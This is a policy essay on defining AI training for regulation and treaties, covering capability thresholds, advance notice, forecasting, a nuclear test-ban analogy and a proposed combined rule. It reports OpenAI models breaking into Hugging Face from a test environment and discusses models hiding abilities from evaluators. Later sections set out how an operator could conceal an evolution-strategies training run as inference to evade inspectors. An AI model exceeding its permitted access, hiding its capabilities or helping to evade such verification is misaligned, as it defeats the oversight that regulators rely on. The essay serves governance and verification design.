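Several companies already base decisions on their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, and METR concluded in June that OpenAI's Sol did not reach it. METR could not rely on its time-horizon estimates for Sol, so this was an expert judgment based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

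Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. After four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Naam cites an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and leave AI's share open.

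Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that METR's access depends on company policy. A statutory test would need to give someone other than the developer a right of access and a way to see the evidence.

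The EU's "high-impact capabilities" standard compares a model with its competitors, so the standard moves whenever one of them releases something better. A provider can offer benchmark results to rebut the presumption, but the choice of harness could make the same model look like a leader or a distant follower. The campaign group PauseAI proposes a fixed comparison, with a threshold that includes models that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. PauseAI concedes, as Scholefield and colleagues note, that capabilities are hard to predict and that such a threshold may be hard to enforce.

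Scholefield and colleagues also describe a disagreement about what a score proves. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is not the same as helping a novice make a weapon. He suggests tests that would persuade policymakers directly, such as a randomized trial of whether novices could make a weapon with a model's help. His inference from failure depends on how well the test elicits the model's abilities, so it would not hold for a model that behaved like o3 in the chemistry experiment. Miotti and Wasil would make developers responsible for providing evidence of safety, which would give developers a reason to test thoroughly.

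Proposals about automated AI research would set thresholds based on an activity and its pace. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded with a plan under which officials would first specify which automated research activities are likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. Companies that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move people and computing power to safety research or to wider use of existing models. IFP leaves open whether the thresholds should depend on speed or on the kind of capability. It also notes that Anthropic's tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend line, while Epoch's tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since proposed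 a loss-based measure for pacing, the perplexity of its base models.

METR's newest tests cover the abilities such a threshold would need to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents evidence on public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the update has much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Improvement has remained exponential on tasks that a computer can score. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Opus 5.5 and other recent models did reach "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. How far AI can take over research depends heavily on choosing research directions, which is also hard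 to score. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

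## Regulators' experience: what can be declared before a run starts

Suppose a developer starts fine-tuning a model on Monday, and on Friday inspectors find that the model's score on the agreed tasks has risen by more than the legal limit. Under a capability test, the run counts as training from Monday. If training needs approval, a developer who started without it broke the law on Monday, but nobody could have known until Friday.

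The developer had no fair notice, and the regulator had no chance to stop the job. The model also exists by Friday, and while a court can fine the developer, it can't recover weights that somebody has already stolen or published.

A ban on capability gains creates the same difficulty. A developer can obey a ban on backward passes by not running any, but the only sure way to avoid a capability gain is to leave the weights alone. Whether a company asked for approval before a small fine-tuning job would therefore depend on how cautious it was.

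### Notice in Europe and the United States

The EU doesn't require approval, but according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the "high-impact capabilities" standard, or after the provider learns that it will. A provider could hardly apply that standard before a run, because there is no model to test yet. But the Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, and providers can know the amount of computation in advance. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page reproduces the EU's reasoning, which is that training takes considerable planning and developers have to allocate the computation at the outset.

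The two weeks that Article 52 allows for giving notice can be longer than the training run. At half speed, 100,000 H100 chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over two days. A company normally plans such a run months ahead, so the two weeks begin long before training starts. But if it decides during a smaller run to continue past 10²⁵, it can finish the model before the notice is due. Article 52 also doesn't require it to wait for a reply.

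A provider can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. A provider that sends the notice before training has no benchmark results for that model and can offer only a forecast. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, for example after an alert from its scientific panel, and the provider must then wait six months before asking it to reconsider. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act uses systemic risk more as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models than as a concrete threshold. That criticism fits designation better than the presumption, which sets a numerical threshold.

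Whether California's SB 53 covers a developer depends partly on what the developer intends, so a company can know its status on the first day of a run. The law doesn't require the company to tell the state about the run.

Executive Order 14110 went further and required companies to report "ongoing or planned activities" related to training the largest models. A company can report a plan truthfully even if the plan later changes. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required companies to report every quarter, including on their plans for the next six months, but this reporting never began.

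### The first year of European notices

The EU's notification duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission reports that during that year its AI Office received information from providers and discussed compliance with them. Nobody appears to have published how many notices arrived or how long before each run they were sent.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security and outside evaluation, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. None of the requests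 it describes concern the duty to notify in Article 52, so they provide little evidence about whether advance notice works.

The EU has heard late about at least one serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. Reporting an incident is a different duty from reporting a training run, but both depend on the company telling the regulator in time.

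If notice fails, the Commission has to deal with a finished model. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A company that withdraws a model from the EU market still has the weights, and if it has published them, so do many other people.

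### Forecasting loss and capability

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability than computation, but they don't believe anyone can confidently predict a model's capability before training. No one knows how much training would produce a dangerous model either, so they set the limits low. For the same reason, they reject waiting and pausing later, since the first clear warning might come from a model that is already dangerous.

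Developers can forecast loss much better. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code by fitting a curve to models trained by the same method with about a ten-thousandth of the computation. GPT-4's loss was close to the curve. OpenAI published this after the run, so outsiders cannot confirm when it made the forecast. Later research found that predictions from Hoffmann's formula get worse as the gap between the small runs and the large one grows. A regulator should therefore want to see some fairly large trial runs too.

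The closer a run's expected loss reduction is to the legal limit, the more accurate the forecast has to be. By Kaplan's formula, raising training computation from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.203, to 1.665. If the forecast of the final loss can be wrong by 1%, the reduction could be anywhere from 0.186 to 0.220. A developer could confidently declare this run as training if the limit were 0.1 and confidently leave it undeclared if the limit were 0.5, but would not know whether to declare it if the limit were 0.2.

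Such forecasts also need earlier models trained in the same way on similar data. Before starting reinforcement learning, a developer may not know whether loss on ordinary text will rise or fall.

Some capability forecasts have succeeded. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. But its report on GPT-4 also describes a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Scores on that test had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A curve fitted to the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

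Forecasts are weakest for the abilities that most concern regulators. If every earlier model has scored zero on a dangerous task, the developer has no trend to extend and cannot tell whether the next model will score zero or 50%.

Developers can declare a run's computation with much less forecasting because they control it. A company that promises to stop at 9 × 10²³ FLOP can do so however the model turns out. But the same amount of computation produces more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would match the capability of a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

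The draft treaty lets the head of its technical agency change the limits immediately when waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it. Such a change could make an approved run illegal partway through, so the treaty would need a rule for runs already under way.

### A treaty that limited an outcome

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT). But yield, like capability, is an outcome. Weapon designers predict it before the test and learn the true figure only after the explosion.

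The two governments therefore reached an understanding that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. The text, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, didn't define "slight". In 1976, Scowcroft instructed the American ambassador not to commit the United States to any permissible size of breach (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*).

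The same memorandum confirmed that the United States would go on planning tests with yields of up to 150 kilotons. If predictions are as likely to be too low as too high, half the tests planned for exactly 150 kilotons will exceed the limit. Two directors of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to this looseness:

- Iklé, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, called the understanding "too loose" in 1976 and wanted tighter criteria.
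- Warnke, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Warnke)*, called the testing policy "defective" in 1977. He proposed testing only devices whose maximum credible yield was 150 kilotons.

Warnke's proposal amounts to a safety margin. If actual yields were normally distributed around the predicted yield with a standard deviation of 10%, a test planned for 125 kilotons would exceed 150 about 2% of the time.

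The other side also had to measure the explosion from a distance, using seismic waves. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification* that American methods in 1974 had a "factor-of-2" uncertainty, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. There was also a systematic error, because American scientists had based their formula largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

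The Soviet sites also transmitted seismic waves well, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. In 1977 an American scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid missing violations. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed such claims on a failure to account for geology. According to a document on the FAS website, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1988 that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

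That same year, American instruments measured the yield of an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, while distant Soviet stations measured it at 140, the planned yield. The State Department declared that the test complied.

Inspectors of AI models would face a choice like the panel's whenever they suspected that a model was more capable than its test scores indicated. If they added a large allowance for hidden ability, they would miss fewer violations but accuse more innocent developers.

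An imprecise measurement can still deter cheating. Van der Vink and Paine estimated that a country that tested at 300 kilotons had less than a 1 in 40 chance of a reading at or below the 150-kiloton limit, and the same chance of a reading above 600. A developer that trains a model well past a capability limit runs a similar risk of being caught, unless it can make the model hide its ability.

The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990. The 150-kiloton limit still applied to the actual yield, but the duty to accept monitoring now depended on the planned yield, so each side knew its duties before a test. Each had to accept on-site inspection of tests planned above 35 kilotons, and measurement of the shock wave beside the explosion for tests planned above 50. A device planned for 35 kilotons would have to be more than four times as powerful as expected to break the limit.

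The draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar gap, requiring reporting from 10²² FLOP and banning training above 10²⁴. However, the test-ban treaty's tolerance for mistakes would suit AI poorly. An explosion of 155 kilotons is over in a moment, although its designers keep what they learned, whereas a model that slightly exceeds a capability limit still exists afterward and its owner can copy it. Allowing two slight breaches a year would therefore add two such models every year.

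A delayed start could also do more damage under an AI treaty. The 1974 treaty did not take effect until 1976, and both sides were free to test large weapons in the meantime. The American ones had yields about two to seven times the limit. If an AI treaty allowed a similar delay, companies could rush to train models that would remain in use long after the limits began.

### The tests in order of declarability

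| Test | What the developer knows before starting | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Backward pass | whether the code runs one | a change of method during the job |
| Optimizer state | which optimizer it will use, and how many numbers that keeps | a change of optimizer |
| Persistence | whether it intends to keep the result | a later decision to save the weights |
| Loss reduction | a good forecast for ordinary large runs, a poor one for reinforcement learning | a result close to the limit |
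| Capability gain | a rough forecast at best | an unexpected ability, or better testing |

The first two tests are about equally easy to declare, because both describe the method, which developers choose. The repaired backward-pass test, which requires the gradients to update the weights, is slightly harder, because a researcher might compute gradients to study a model, save them, and decide a week later to apply them. The broader definition suggested earlier, any procedure that uses a loss, error or reward to compute new stored weights, is as easy to declare as the repaired test. It also covers a switch to forward-only training partway through a job.

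Persistence ranks in the middle, because a developer can easily declare that it intends to delete the weights and then change its mind. Loss reduction ranks above capability gain because developers can forecast it better, and can watch the loss during a run and stop when it reaches the limit.

### Four repairs

The simplest fix is to attach the legal duties to a declared plan. The developer states the method, the data, the maximum computation and whether it will keep the weights, and going beyond the plan is itself a breach. A maximum works better than an estimate because the developer commits to stopping there and doesn't have to predict anything correctly. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so a provider could properly estimate 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that takes 1.05 × 10²⁵.

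A declared purpose should not decide the outcome. The 1976 companion to the test-ban treaty applied the same 150-kiloton limit to individual explosions for peaceful uses such as excavation, so neither side could avoid the limit by calling a weapons test an engineering project. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter rule that would treat any unauthorized development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended.

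Declarations also give away information. War on the Rocks, a website on defense and foreign policy, published an article about a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of computation. Even summary records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how quickly a country can assemble computing power. A capability forecast would probably reveal more, because a rival would learn what the developer expects its next model to do.

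A regulator could also add a safety margin, which works fairly well for loss. If the limit is a reduction of 0.2 and forecasts can be off by about 0.02, the regulator can require notice whenever the forecast exceeds 0.18. For capability, the margin would have to be much larger. Given the measurement errors in the earlier comparison of two OpenAI models, a developer who wanted to be 95% sure that a model's time horizon had not doubled would have to measure the new horizon at no more than about 0.7 times the old one, so the model would have to test worse after training than before. This margin covers only the error in testing a finished model, and forecasting the result before training would add more error.

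Regulators can also check the model during the run. Both versions of the draft treaty, including the one in *Article IV*, let the technical agency ask for checkpoints and order a pause if they show worrying capabilities. Checking checkpoints would work well for loss, which takes little computation to measure. Thorough capability tests take longer, at least one to two weeks in METR's case. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so a run of that size could finish before the first results came back.

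The developer would therefore have to stop and wait at each checkpoint. With a check after every fourfold increase in computation from 10²² FLOP, the stops would come at 4 × 10²², 1.6 × 10²³ and 6.4 × 10²³. Three stops would add three to six weeks to a 12-day run. That delay might be acceptable for a run close to a dangerous level, but companies would resist it for routine work. A new ability could still appear after the last stop.

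Finally, a law could hold developers liable only for capability gains they should have foreseen. This would solve the problem of fair notice, because a developer who could not have known would not be punished, but it would also give companies a reason to avoid forecasting. The EU's duty has a similar weakness, since one of its triggers is the provider learning that its model will meet the standard.

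A regulator could address this by requiring a forecast before every large run, along with the results of the smaller runs behind it. Under a comparable provision of the test-ban treaty, each side would give the other the yields of two tests for each distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its instruments. The United States did not seek ratification at the time, and the exchange took place only in 1988, after most of the accusations. Regulators under an AI agreement would need the calibration data before they judged the first run.

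Even with good forecasts, liability applies only after harm has occurred. It can compensate the victims of a fraud or a leak, and the prospect of paying may make a company more careful. It offers much less protection against the catastrophes that Scher and colleagues want to prevent, because no company could pay for them and there might be no court left to hear the case.

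## The same workloads under every test

Developers can declare a run's method in advance far more easily than its result, but a test based on easily declared facts may misclassify some workloads. One way to compare the tests, including the simple rule that any change to a model's weights is training, is to apply them all to the same workloads.

The risk depends on whether a workload can make a lasting improvement to a model's capabilities. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning by evolution strategies can all do this, and so can test-time training if the operator keeps the updated weights. These four should count as training. Protein design, long prompts and better software around a model should not, because they only use an existing model.

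### Nine workloads, six tests

The table uses the wording of each test from earlier sections and sets no minimum size. The loss and capability tests apply only if the stored weights change. The optimizer-state test counts only numbers that a program keeps from one weight update to the next.

| Workload | Should it count? | Any weight change | Backward pass | Optimizer state | Persistence | Loss reduction | Capability gain |
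|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with Adam | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning on an existing model | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | unclear: loss on ordinary text may rise | yes, if the tasks cover the skill |
| Fine-tuning by evolution strategies | yes | yes | no, a miss: forward passes only | no, a miss: no running averages | yes | unclear: loss on ordinary text may rise | yes, if the tasks cover the skill |
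| Large attribution study | no | no | yes, a false alarm: gradients but no update | no | no | no | no |
| Protein design through a frozen model | no | no | yes, a false alarm: the gradient changes the protein | no: the weights stay fixed | no | no | no |
| Test-time training, reset | no | yes, a false alarm: the change is temporary | yes, a false alarm | unclear: some designs use momentum | no | no: the old weights return | no: the old weights return |
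| Test-time training, saved | yes | yes | yes | unclear: some designs use momentum | yes | unclear: a few documents barely move the average | unclear: small gains may stay below the limit |
| Very long prompt | no | no | no | no | no | no | no: better answers, same weights |
| New agent harness | no | no | no | no | no | no | no: higher score, same weights |
| **False alarms** | | 1 | 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
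| **Misses** | | 0 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |

The persistence test classifies every workload here correctly and the plain rule misclassifies only one, partly because of which workloads are on the list. Rounding a model's weights to fit a cheaper chip changes them permanently, so adding rounding to the list would give each test one more false alarm. The persistence test's classification of test-time training can also change after the run if the operator decides to save the result.

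The optimizer-state test gives a wrong result whether or not test-time training uses momentum. With momentum, it wrongly covers the version that resets the weights, and without momentum, it fails to cover the version that saves them.

The loss and capability tests have the same range of possible misses, but a regulator can narrow the capability test's range by choosing a wider set of tasks.

None of the six tests counts the harness or the long prompt as training, although both can improve a model's results. If a law on training should cover such gains, each test has two more misses than its column shows.

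### Joining tests with "or" and "and"

A law that counts an activity as training if it meets either of two tests misses only what both tests miss, but it wrongly includes everything that either test wrongly includes. Combining the backward-pass and optimizer-state tests this way helps very little, because both miss evolution strategies. Combining the backward-pass and capability tests covers evolution strategies if the capability test uses well-chosen tasks, but the law would still treat protein designers as if they were training a model.

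A law that counted a workload as training only if it involved both a backward pass and a lasting change to the weights would have no false alarms on the list, but it would still miss evolution strategies.

The broader definition suggested earlier classifies these workloads more accurately than any of these pairs. It covers any procedure that uses a loss, error or reward to compute new values for stored weights. It misclassifies only test-time training that resets, and the exemption for small updates that the software resets automatically corrects that error.

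Adding a second condition about purpose, such as an intention to make the model more capable, would change none of the nine answers. It might exempt the transcoders that researchers train to study other models, but an inspector would have to find out what the developer intended. Scher and colleagues point out that numerical limits, which are common in treaties, prevent disputes over interpreting qualitative language.

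A condition about scale is easier to check, but at 10²² FLOP it would miss most published fine-tuning by evolution strategies. A regulator could set a lower threshold for subjects that seem especially dangerous, as Executive Order 14110 did for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which had a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations instead of 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether that made sense. Specialized biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the computation of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many small developers.

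Other proposals use several limits. Tolga Bilge's plan, described in the treaty review by Scholefield and colleagues, would allow training above 10²³ FLOP only in a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. PauseAI adds the number of parameters to its threshold. Heim and Koessler see little benefit in adding it, because parameter count already affects computation, and a developer can remove some parameters after training without necessarily weakening the model.

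### A presumption that the developer can rebut

The law can tolerate more false alarms if an alarm leads only to a request for records. Heim and Koessler recommend that a crude measure trigger cheap, provisional duties, while a more precise one can justify expensive, final ones. They cite the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then move to a thorough study. They also cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

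They would select AI models by training computation and use capability tests to decide which safeguards each model needs. A company could drop early precautions that turned out unnecessary. They read the EU's AI Act, whose presumption a provider can rebut, in much the same way.

The presumption suggested earlier, that a job with more than 10²² FLOP of forward and backward passes is training, would be easier to rebut than the EU's. To rebut the EU's, a provider may have to show that a model lacks certain abilities, which Heim and Koessler explain is difficult. Showing that a job left the weights unchanged, which would rebut the suggested presumption, requires only the job's records and a comparison of the weights before and after it.

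If an operator refuses to provide records, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

The burden would fall on university groups as well as large companies. At the price Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a job of 10²² FLOP costs about $7,000. Many university groups could afford that, and few have a compliance department. The exceptions procedure in the draft by Scher and colleagues would help, because it can give selected kinds of work a presumption of approval between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A research group that registered its attribution software once could then run it repeatedly with little paperwork.

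### Method before the run, capability after it

A combined rule can use the method to decide whether a job is training, and use the model's capability to decide what happens next:

1. Before a job starts, the developer checks whether it will use a loss, error or reward to compute new values for stored weights. If so, the job is training, unless the updates are small and the software resets them automatically.
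2. If training on the model will exceed 10²² FLOP in total, including earlier runs, the developer declares the method and a maximum amount of computation, then waits for approval.
3. If inspectors find an undeclared job above 10²² FLOP that runs backward passes, or whose answers no registered model can reproduce, they presume that it is training. The operator can rebut this with records.
4. After training, inspectors compare the model with its registered earlier version on the same tasks. The result determines what security the model needs and whether the developer may release it.

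The fourth step does not make an earlier run illegal, because a surprising score only adds duties from then on.

Inspectors could not run a full capability test after every small update. Once a model has had a thorough evaluation, Heim and Koessler would repeat it periodically and whenever changes amount to a new model family. A good result should not end all precautions. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, has said that evaluations cannot yet act as a "certification" that a system is safe.

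### A run with evolution strategies

In the toy model, a copy with the weight raised from 2 to 2.1 has a lower loss than a copy with the weight cut to 1.9. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes a form of evolution strategies in which the program first rescales the scores, here to +1 for the better copy and −1 for the worse one. It then multiplies each score by the direction of that copy's nudge and averages the results: (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) / 2 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves to 2.01, the same as after the first Adam step. The program used the scores to set a new weight, so the job is training under the first step of the combined rule.

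Developers can have ordinary reasons to use evolution strategies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) aims to make a model's answer to a question agree with its separate answer about whether it knows. The model processes the two questions independently, so standard backpropagation cannot calculate a gradient across them, but evolution strategies need only a score for the pair. A developer doing such work could easily declare it.

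The experiments in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* used too little computation to need approval, but they raised an 8-billion-weight model's accuracy on the number puzzle from 8.1% to 61.2%. A model that solves puzzles better is not dangerous, but a developer could use no more computation to reward a model for finding security flaws in software, and a test based only on computation would allow it. The capability test should therefore also apply before any release, however small the last run was, though this would not help if the developer kept the model private.

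A larger hidden run is harder to deal with. Suppose an operator with 1,000 H100 chips, all supposedly doing inference, uses 2 × 10²² FLOP to run evolution strategies, which need no backward passes. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL reaches up to 91% of the speed of ordinary batch inference, so the workload would look much like inference. Network traffic would be little help in detecting the run, because the chips share only one score per altered copy of the model and regenerate the random changes themselves. With 1,048,576 copies at 4 bytes each, that is about 4 MB per step, compared with about 28 GB to share the full gradient of a 14-billion-weight model at 16 bits.

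The second marker in the combined rule is designed for this case. The program in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* adds noise to the weights layer by layer, generates answers with the altered model, and then subtracts the noise. If inspectors took one of those answers and re-ran its question on the registered weights, the probabilities would not match.

A dishonest operator would hand over only answers from the unaltered model, so the marker works only if inspectors can account for nearly all of the chips' time. If 5% of that time were unexplained, the operator would have the equivalent of 50 chips, enough to finish the run in under five days. The chips need to share little data, so the operator could scatter this capacity across many machines. The combined rule would cover any developer who declares such a run and make it possible to punish one exposed by a whistleblower, but inspectors would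 not reliably find a hidden run.

### An attribution study

The attribution study by Chang and colleagues used slightly too little computation to trigger the presumption, but the same analysis for a model the size of Chinchilla would trigger it.

Under the first step, the study isn't training because the program computes no new weights. The developer would do best to register it in advance as an analysis job, and would then need evidence that it is one. Cryptographic fingerprints taken before and after the study would show whether the weights had changed. Inspectors could read the code and watch it run on harmless text, then compare the chips' activity with their activity during the real study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a similar arrangement for inference on sensitive data, but cautions that nobody knows how much these activity patterns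 vary between workloads. A match would only be supporting evidence, because attribution and training run nearly the same passes.

Saving the gradients adds little risk because the program calculates them all at the same weights, so together they are enough for only one large training step elsewhere.

The roughly 54,000 test steps that Chang and colleagues took for each method changed weights, but the exemption for small updates that the software resets would cover them. At the collection's average of about 440 tokens per text, these steps take about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than 1/5,000 of the main analysis. If the fingerprints match at the end, there is no new model to test for capability.

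### Objections to a more complicated rule

A rule with several steps gives developers more places to argue. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026) proposes rules for technology that infers people's mental states, with three tiers of duties, a category of presumed prohibitions and seven questions for sorting cases. It considers the objection that such a structure can create a false appearance of precision and that companies may classify their activities strategically. It accepts that its thresholds are provisional legal design and not validated measurements.

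The combined rule is open to the same criticism. A regulator would have to choose the computation limit, the largest exempt update, the capability tasks and the gain that triggers further duties. A developer could present a training run as test-time training that resets, but save one copy at the end. Even perfect enforcement would not show that the chosen limits reduce the risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes this point about technical rules in general.

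Heim and Koessler prefer easily measured quantities for deciding who has to comply, because companies can then tell whether the rules apply to them. The first two steps largely use such quantities, since a developer can check its own code and plan its computation. The presumption and the capability test depend much more on methods that nobody has tried at scale.

Scher and colleagues suggest introducing their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. A regulator could similarly apply the presumption for a year without penalties. Operators would explain each alarm, and the regulator would learn how many came from attribution, protein design and other harmless work before deciding how much an alarm should count against an operator.
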